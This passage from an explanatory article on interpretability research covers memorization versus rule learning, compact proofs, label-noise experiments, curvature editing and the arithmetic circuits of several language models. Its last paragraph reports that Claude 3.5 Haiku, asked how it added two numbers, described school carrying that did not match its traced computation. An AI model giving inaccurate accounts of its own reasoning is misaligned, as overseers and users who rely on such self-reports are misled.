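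These results agree with the count at the start of this section, in which the rule needs coordinates for each number and the table needs an entry for each pair. The estimates for addition were within a factor of two of the theoretical values. But few of the memorizing networks were directly comparable with the addition networks, because the researchers trusted the estimates for random tables only up to a width of 25, and the estimates for larger tables did not grow with the square of the width.

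The coefficient doesn't count every part of the solution separately. A count of stored coordinates would rise with each added frequency, but at the largest modulus, networks learned between four and seven circuits of different frequencies and their coefficients were within about 10% of each other.

The researchers also estimated the coefficient during training. The estimates used only the training data but closely followed the loss on held-out data, and the researchers concluded that the estimates could detect the change from memorization to generalization. A commenter objected that the fall in training loss might explain the rise in the estimates. The estimates are also harder to interpret before training ends, because the coefficient's definition assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

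### Proofs of accuracy

A correct account of a network's algorithm should make it easier to prove that the network works. To prove that a lookup table is accurate, we have to check every entry, but an argument about a step shared by many inputs can cover them all at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

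Each network had one attention head and no MLP. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. It then copied the numbers it attended to into the output, so the largest number usually got the highest score.

Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. They also counted the numbers that someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the proof's account of its structure. Here are three of the proofs:

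| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) |
| Check separate parts of the network | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |

Running every input treats the network as a lookup table, with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The second proof is about four million times shorter. Because attention produces a weighted average, the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. If the network is right on all these simplified versions of an input, it is also right on the input itself.

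The third proof avoids checking every combination of three values, but the accuracy it guarantees is well below the network's true accuracy. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that more closely matched the simplified account of attention. A tight guarantee from a short proof is therefore good evidence that the account is correct.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret. A proof that replaces part of a network with a simple approximation has to allow for the resulting errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated the matrices that control attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They call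 this problem compounding structureless noise.

The guaranteed accuracy also depends on how well the proof handles the errors. For one approximation of the path that bypasses the attention head, the best method guaranteed 63.3% accuracy, while a standard method guaranteed 0.0003%. So a network may contain a general algorithm even if nobody can find a short proof of its accuracy.

A failed proof sometimes reveals a faulty explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that had learned operations such as combining permutations. The proofs supported the proposed explanation for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which they gave no guarantee turned out not to fit it.

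### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, argues in its 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes making the best estimate under the assumption that errors have no structure unless someone points it out. For the network that picks the largest number, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. These estimates are not guaranteed, because someone may later find structure that changes them.

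ARC measures the quality of such an explanation with surprise accounting, which adds up two numbers of bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to specify its details. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If TRUE and FALSE were equally likely for each combination, this result would have 256 bits of surprise.

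| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates in the two halves do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so once we know the last gate is an OR, each TRUE output takes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, to specify. The complete explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them must be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

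Surprise accounting looks for an explanation of why this particular circuit gives its answers, rather than the shortest description of the answers, which here is just "always TRUE". ARC also applies it to memorization. If no explanation has a lower total than the lookup table, the lookup table is a good enough explanation. For a network that gets every sum modulo 113 right, a better explanation would need a total below the full table's 87,000 bits.

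The total still depends on what we count as possible. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit if the only alternative is an AND. It would take four bits if all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely.

The other measures depend on similar choices. For addition modulo 113, the rule becomes shorter than a table at 11 pairs when both are written in Python. When Varma and colleagues measured the size of the weights instead, the rule became smaller only at a little under 1,500 pairs. By the rough estimate from compressed files, the trained network is longer than even the full table. These results come from encoding the same task in different ways, so none of them gives the point at which a network must stop using a table.

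The length of the shortest possible program would be a more general standard. The choice of programming language affects this length by at most a constant, but for a task this small, the constant could be larger than the whole table. No procedure can compute the length for every table, so researchers can find short descriptions but generally can't prove that no shorter one exists. A description much shorter than the table is evidence that the network shares something between cases, while a long one may only mean that the compression method missed the pattern. Even a short description could consist of heuristics, such as the 1,036 patterns that determine every legal move in Othello.

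## Networks that hold a rule and memorized cases at once

When a network gives the right answer to a training example, it may have computed the answer, remembered it, or done both. Researchers can separate these possibilities by mislabeling some training examples. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 113 lists 64 as the answer to (100, 50). The rule gives 37, so a network that reliably answers 64 must have memorized that example.

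Researchers can replace the correct answers to some training examples with wrong ones, which are called label noise. Because they know which examples they altered, they can measure the rule and the memorized cases separately. Accuracy on held-out examples measures how well the network generalizes, and agreement with the wrong labels measures how much it has memorized. They can also count how often the network gives the right answer to an altered example, even though it was trained on the wrong one.

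Wrong labels also change what weight decay can remove. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, the memorized cases became unnecessary once the rule produced the same answers. No rule produces random wrong answers, so removing the larger weights that store them raises the training loss.

### Five outcomes on modular addition

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on addition modulo 97. Each had a single layer of 500 neurons, which squared their inputs. The researchers varied the share of the table used for training, the share of wrong labels (from none to 90%) and the strength of regularization. They sorted the trained networks by accuracy:

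| Outcome | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Memorized |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | Below 90%, but above the share of right labels | Some memorized, the rest corrected |
| Full inversion | At least 90% | About the share of right labels | Corrected |
| Memorization | Below 90% | At least 90% | Memorized |
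| Confusion or forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Not fully memorized |

"Inversion" means the network is more accurate on held-out pairs than on its training labels. The 90% cut-off is too coarse when 10% or fewer of the labels are wrong, because a network that corrected all of them would still match at least 90% of its training labels and count as coexistence.

In one set of runs, the training set contained half the table, and 35% of its labels were wrong (about 1,650 of 4,700). Without weight decay, the network scored close to 100% on both the training labels and the held-out pairs. With moderate weight decay, it gave the right answer for some of the mislabeled pairs. With more, it did so for nearly all of them, so its accuracy on the training labels levelled off at about 65% while its held-out accuracy reached 100%. With still more weight decay, the network learned the rule and then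 lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. Networks with very little training data or very many wrong labels memorized everything and did not generalize.

Researchers disagree over whether grokking needs regularization. Without weight decay or any other regularization, these networks generalized even when many labels were wrong. But when Doshi and colleagues used ReLU neurons or the more common cross-entropy loss, the networks needed more regularization to generalize.

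A network that answers from memory can still be computing the right answer. On the individual altered examples that Doshi and colleagues plotted, the network's scores had two peaks, one at the right answer given by the rule and one at the memorized wrong label. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label was higher. With moderate weight decay, the two were about equal, and with strong weight decay, the peak at the wrong label almost disappeared.

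Doshi and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. The rule uses waves, so they measured how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave. They split the weights into frequency components, found each component's share of the total squared size, and added up the squares of the shares. This sum, called the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if one component has the whole share and 1/97 if all 97 components have equal shares.

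In the coexistence runs, the neurons formed a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratio, agreement with the wrong labels fell while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest ratio, held-out accuracy fell and the network kept its memorized answers. In a partial-inversion network, removing the high-ratio neurons even increased agreement with the wrong labels, because fewer neurons then counteracted the memorizing ones.

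The two groups of neurons partly overlap in function. Squaring the inputs produces the term required for the rule, along with unwanted terms that the low-ratio neurons also help cancel when weight decay is weak or absent. Removing these neurons can therefore raise the loss on held-out pairs even when accuracy doesn't change.

Weight decay and dropout largely replaced the memorizing neurons with wave-like ones. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's activations, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output. In transformers and deeper networks, only weight decay led to full inversion.

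### Recovering a rule from a network with 80% wrong labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested whether a network can learn a rule that hardly shows in its answers. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 17 to 4,097 neurons on half the table for addition modulo 113. In the hardest case, 80% of the training labels were wrong, so the networks saw about 5,100 wrong answers and 1,280 right ones. These networks answered held-out pairs poorly.

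Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights. Two of them set its response to each value of a and b, and the third sets its effect on the score of each candidate answer. Liu and Lu separated the rule from the memorized cases as follows:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the neuron's output weights and find the strongest frequency.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three lists.
3. Do the same for every neuron, and test the resulting network on held-out pairs.
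4. Build a second network from everything that step 2 removed, and test it on the wrong labels.

The first network answered held-out pairs almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The second reproduced many of the wrong labels but contributed little to held-out accuracy.

The filter forces every neuron into the wave form that the rule needs, but waves alone are not enough to implement the rule. As in the networks that He and colleagues studied, a neuron helps to add a and b only if the phase of its output wave equals the sum of the phases of its two input waves. If the phases were unrelated, the useful terms would cancel across neurons. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately matched, although less closely as the share of wrong labels rose. Training must have produced that match, because filtering doesn't change the phase of the wave it keeps.

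They also replaced the ReLU function in trained networks, without retraining, with either the square function or reverse ReLU, which outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Reverse ReLU keeps the symmetric part of ReLU, |x|/2, and reverses the sign of the linear part, x/2. Held-out accuracy stayed the same or improved, while agreement with the wrong labels fell. This suggests that the rule relies on the symmetric part and the memorized cases rely more on the linear part.

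Selecting whole neurons worked much less well than filtering. Liu and Lu ranked neurons either by inverse participation ratio or by "strength", the largest contribution a neuron could make to any score. They then kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of pairs. This improved held-out accuracy somewhat, especially when few labels were wrong. But filtering the selected neurons still gave worse results than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

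In Liu and Lu's ReLU networks, one neuron can contribute to both the rule and the memorized cases. Doshi and colleagues, however, could separate the two by removing neurons. Their main networks used squaring neurons and a different loss, and 35% of the labels were wrong in the example where separate groups of neurons handled the rule and the memorized cases. Whether researchers can separate the two by removing neurons therefore depends on the network, and failing to do so doesn't mean the rule is absent.

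Liu and Lu acknowledge two limitations of the filter. First, the two filtered networks do not add up to the original. If one part of a neuron's weights gives it an input of 3 and the other gives −2, the intact ReLU neuron outputs 1, but the separate parts output 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Second, like restricted loss, the filter requires knowing in advance that the rule uses waves. The strength score doesn't require this, but it recovers much less of the rule.

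The evidence from a transformer is weaker. Liu and Lu kept the 20 strongest frequencies in its output map and removed the others:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right training labels | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wrong training labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Held-out pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The filter removed most of the memorized answers but left more than a third of them, and held-out accuracy remained well short of perfect.

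A network's design can also prevent it from memorizing the wrong labels. Liu and Lu tested networks that had to use the same weights for both inputs. These networks give the same output for (100, 50) and (50, 100), so they cannot memorize a different wrong answer for each. When the wrong labels were the same in both orders, the networks memorized all of them and still generalized if they were wide enough.

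### Memorized answers that depend on the general method

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that a network's memorized cases were more closely connected to its rule than they would be if the network stored them separately and used them in place of the rule. They trained small transformers from scratch on sums of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the labels wrong in the main experiments. Each wrong label differed from the right answer in every digit, so the training set might give 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473.

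By step 4,000, the network gave the right answers to nearly all the altered examples, although it had seen only wrong answers for them in training. It began to memorize the wrong labels after about step 5,000, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still answering nearly all new sums correctly.

The general method kept working on the memorized examples. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of the answer to an altered sum, the network produced the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. In the example above, it would continue "5" with "485".

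They also used the network's output map to read a provisional first digit from the activations after each layer. At layer 2, this digit was right for about 50% of the altered sums and matched the memorized answer for about 10%. At layer 3, it was right for almost none and matched the memorized answer for nearly all. The network had computed much of the correct answer before replacing it with the memorized one.

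A second task tested whether recalling memorized answers requires the general method's intermediate steps. It used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the mentor, Drew, is the bridge entity. The network has to identify Drew to answer this as a new question, but it could recall a memorized wrong answer without doing so.

Du and colleagues used linear probes to find the directions in the activations that identified the bridge entity, then removed those directions. For comparison, they removed a random direction instead. Removing the bridge entity's directions hurt answers to new questions the most, but it also substantially reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answers. So the network used the bridge entity to retrieve wrong answers that had no logical connection to it.

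Du and colleagues conclude that the network stores its wrong answers by slightly adjusting its existing method rather than in a separate lookup table. In the addition task, neurons in the upper layers shifted their usual responses slightly to fit the exceptions. Even an answer that the network must have memorized may therefore rely on computation shared with other inputs. As with the stored facts about athletes, if ablating a shared component damages an answer, that doesn't show the answer was computed.

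The order of learning varies between studies. Du and colleagues' networks generalized first and memorized later, whereas networks that grok do the opposite. Liu and Lu report that at the very start of training, accuracy rose slightly earlier on wrongly labeled examples than on correctly labeled ones, and they cite a similar result for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

The MNIST result is probably not evidence of early memorization. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch and only 2.86% of the right ones. But a network that names the wrong digit 97% of the time should match a random wrong label in about one-ninth of those cases, or 10.8%. The same calculation predicts 6.0% after the second epoch, close to the reported 6.47%. (It assumes that the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, as the wrong answers were in the arithmetic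 experiments.)

### Hidden accuracy in image networks

Networks trained on images also contain information that doesn't show in their answers. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several types of image network with up to 100% of the labels shuffled, then built a probe for each layer from its activations and the same shuffled labels. In most networks, at least one layer's probe classified new images more accurately than the network did.

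Early in training, the network and the probes usually improved together. As the network then memorized the wrong labels, its accuracy on new images fell steeply, but the accuracy of the best probes fell less. In many cases, Ketha and Ramaswamy could improve a network immediately by replacing its final weights with those of a linear probe. The information needed for better accuracy was therefore available to the network's last step, but training had set the final weights to fit the wrong labels.

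However, probes can also classify images well above chance from the activations of an untrained network. In some early layers of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, probes on the untrained network beat the best accuracy the network reached at any point when trained with many wrong labels. A probe that outperforms the trained network is therefore not always evidence that training produced the useful information. It also doesn't identify a rule, since image classes have no simple formula like the one for modular addition.

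### Why memorized cases can look flat

Using the filter for modular addition requires knowing the form of the rule. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate rules from memorized cases without that knowledge. Their Goodfire study uses loss curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift.

The loss on a single memorized example curves very sharply along some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights that store the example can destroy the answer. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports related evidence from image-generating models, using the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image instead of the weights. A new model trained without the ten most memorized images in a training set of 1,024 memorized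 less and had lower average curvature throughout training.

Averaging curvature over a whole dataset reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for a single example and 0 for the other 9,999, while another direction has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the direction that stores the single example is, on average, a hundred times flatter than the shared one.

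Merullo and colleagues used this difference to edit trained models. Measuring the curvature in every direction would be impossible in a large model, so they used an approximation for each weight matrix they edited:

1. Run the model on a large sample of data. Record the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients at its outputs, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes there.
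2. Find the main directions of variation in the activations and in the gradients.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, each pairing one activation direction with one gradient direction.
4. Estimate each component's average curvature by multiplying the strengths of its two directions.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

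The calculation doesn't need a list of memorized examples. The researchers did use such examples to decide which layers to edit.

They first tested the method on an image model with 86 million weights, trained on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. They edited the MLPs in its first and last layers.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the memorized wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
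| Gives the right label for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the model was nearly as accurate on the images with wrong labels as on new ones, so it had kept a general way of classifying these images even while it gave memorized answers. The edit also raised accuracy on new images. Damaging the model could have removed the memorized answers too, but it would not have produced that improvement. The edited model was still less accurate than one trained without wrong labels, which scored 77.2%.

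### The same edit in a language model

Merullo and colleagues then edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights and publicly available training text. They looked for memorized passages from that text instead of using wrong labels. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its first 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly.

Editing MLPs in three of the model's later layers reduced exact recitation of the memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of memorized historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

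The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Type of task | Share of original performance retained |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false logic expressions but fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, a larger relative loss than the table shows for mathematics.

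On one word problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. Not all the edited model's solutions stayed this close to the original's, so this example illustrates the loss but doesn't show how often it takes this form.

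Merullo and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The model may have memorized arithmetic problems, so that the edit deleted some stored answers. Or it may calculate precisely, using directions in the weights that few other tasks need. Such directions would look flat on average even if the model used them to run a general algorithm for addition.

Evidence from factual questions supports this caution. The edit had little effect on some facts that probably occur often in the training text, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on facts about company CEOs, which are probably rarer, fell by 78% relative to the original. The researchers ordered the facts only roughly by frequency, using results from a related model. Since all of these are stored facts, the pattern suggests that the edit spares weights that many examples use, regardless of their function. The edit can therefore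 leave common memorized facts intact, and it could remove a general rule that few training examples use.

Measuring curvature on many different sums instead of general text could help distinguish the two explanations. Directions that implement a shared addition rule should then look sharp, while directions that store separate sums should still look flat. Heuristics would complicate the result, since each affects many sums but not all.

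### How common coexistence is

Coexistence is easy to produce in small networks, both transformers and simpler ones, on tasks such as arithmetic and questions about invented people. But these studies can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in trained networks generally, because the researchers chose the tasks, the share of wrong labels and the regularization. Doshi and colleagues could move the same kind of network from coexistence to full inversion by changing only the weight decay. In Liu and Lu's experiments, the network also had to be large enough to fit all the wrong labels, and it had to be larger when weight decay was stronger.

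Good performance after training on wrong labels doesn't show that a network holds both a rule and memorized cases. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found that models trained to write out the steps of two-step questions still generalized when some steps in the training data were wrong, though less well as the share of errors rose. A model could do this by ignoring the errors, so we also need to know whether it reproduces them.

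Most sums in a large language model's training text are presumably correct, so the rule and a memorized case usually give the same answer, and researchers can't tell from the answer which one produced it. Merullo and colleagues measured how much arithmetic ability the model lost when they removed flat directions, but that loss isn't the share of sums it had memorized. Finding that share would require knowing which sums occurred in training and how much a stored answer and a calculation each contributed to the model's score for the right answer. Researchers can at least search OLMo-2's training text for the sums, but none of these studies measures the two contributions in a large language model.

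## How pretrained language models do arithmetic

It is unclear how much of a language model's arithmetic comes from stored sums, but researchers have traced how several models answer short problems. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models combine many heuristics. Other studies describe a more orderly computation that uses waves like those in the modular-addition network, or separate paths for an answer's size and its last digit. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) divides earlier work into heuristic and structured accounts and says a unified explanation is still missing.

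### Heuristics in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B after pretraining on general text, with no extra training on arithmetic. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four operations and numbers up to 300. They found the important components by copying in activations from runs on other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how the probabilities of the answers changed.

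Researchers found a circuit for arithmetic in which the first MLP adds details about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy information about the numbers and the operation to the equals sign. From about layer 16 on, the MLPs at that position raise the scores of likely answers. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

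The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. It stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later MLPs, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons. They based faithfulness on the ratio of the right answer's score to the highest score for any answer. A circuit can do well on this measure while ranking a wrong answer slightly ahead of the right one, so 0.96 doesn't mean it solves 96% of the problems.

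Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern of scores to the output, in proportion to how active it is. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted which problems activated each neuron, they recognized five types of heuristic:

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so a subtraction gives 0 |
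| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to the result and directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often provide information for later neurons.

To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activated it most with an equal number of problems to which a heuristic applies. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as a match for that heuristic. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched a heuristic.

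The 60% threshold is stricter for some heuristics than for others. About 9% of the subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with a heuristic for that range by only about 9%. But about half the problems begin with an even number, so 60% is not far above chance for a heuristic that detects an even first number.

No single heuristic solves 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose three heuristics apply, and each adds one point to the answers it favours:

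| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last-digit and remainder rules both favour only every thirtieth number, such as 128, 158 and 188. Any range of 30 consecutive numbers contains exactly one of these. (The range rule describes a real neuron, while the other two are made-up examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found.)

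### Ablations, failures and training history

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic and compared the model's accuracy on 100 problems the heuristic applies to with its accuracy on 100 others. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the relevant problems, and by less on the others. The model still solved most of the relevant problems, partly because other heuristics also supported the right answer.

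In the second test, the researchers used the numbers and answer of a single problem to predict which heuristics should matter, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. They found the same pattern in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

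These results are strong evidence against a table of separate sums. If each neuron stored an unrelated collection of sums, a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" wouldn't predict which problems depend on that neuron. But the tests don't show how the neurons come to respond to such ranges, and a general algorithm could produce the same responses.

The failure analysis was less conclusive. Llama3-8B solved 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it solved with 50 it got wrong, to see whether too few heuristics applied to the failures. On average, more heuristics applied to the failed problems, but together they added slightly less to the right answer's score, so the relevant neurons may have responded too weakly. This slight average difference doesn't explain much about individual failures.

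To see whether heuristics had replaced an earlier method, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. In the earlier copies, neurons from the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy, so the researchers found no sign of a separate method that later faded, as memorized cases do in grokking.

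The analysis could have missed memorization before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B is also a weak test case because even the final model solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions.

### The same neurons in code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) checked whether models use the same heuristic neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or as a short story. They studied Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They found the most overlap between the three formats among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they counted more neurons.

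Naganna and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations from successful runs into failed ones, using problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. This corrected most of the failures, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the failures come from how active its neurons are.

However, the copied activations came from a run in which the model had found the answer, and these neurons raise the answer's score. The repair is good evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but it provides little evidence about the earlier stages. All three models date from 2024, so the study extends the heuristics account to new formats without testing it on a newer generation of models.

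### Waves for size and waves for remainders

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights, reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out sums after being trained to add numbers up to 260. Provisional answers read from the model between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. If the model retrieved a stored sum, we would expect the exact answer to appear without this gradual approach.

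For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some of the model's components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that share a remainder with 108, such as all even numbers. Zhou and colleagues described both patterns as waves across the possible answers. Long waves give the answer's approximate size, and short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, give its remainders.

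The model needs both long and short waves. As in the modular-addition network, a long wave barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. A wave with a period of 2 clearly separates 108 from 107 and 109, but it gives 108 and 110 the same score.

Zhou and colleagues removed each kind of wave from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both, and measured accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
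| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also matched the proposed roles. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random starting weights, it developed none. It reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by 1. GPT-2-small, also trained from random weights, reached 54%. It reached 100% when the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed.

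Nikankin and colleagues think these waves are only part of the mechanism, and note that Zhou and colleagues had trained their model specifically on addition. But Zhou's team also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which received four worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 roughly as points in order along a helix, a coil like a spring. A number's distance along the coil gives its size, and its position around the coil gives a remainder. Their version has one direction for size and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so nine coordinates describe each number.

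Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations with the helix for the right one. On average, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real activations. A standard statistical summary with nine coordinates raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result depends on the order of the numbers, not just on having nine adjustable coordinates.

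Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the modular-addition network does. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores.

For 36 + 59, here are the scores that the four circles would give some candidates if each counted equally:

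| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The numbers 95 and 195 get the same score because all four periods divide 100, so the model also needs the direction for size to tell them apart. The high score for 85 fits GPT-J's mistakes, since about 74% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10.

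A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but these errors should then be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant increase in those cases, and suspect that the model makes the mistakes when it turns the helix into scores.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities for a + b to combine the helices for a and b, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answers in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified or additional method, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. They cite the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, some of which respond in ways that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not see in GPT-J.

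### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues also examined 36 + 59. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affected each other. They found two paths:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. It combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to give "a sum near 92".
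2. The other finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. It doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the estimate is for the whole sum. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to its calculation.

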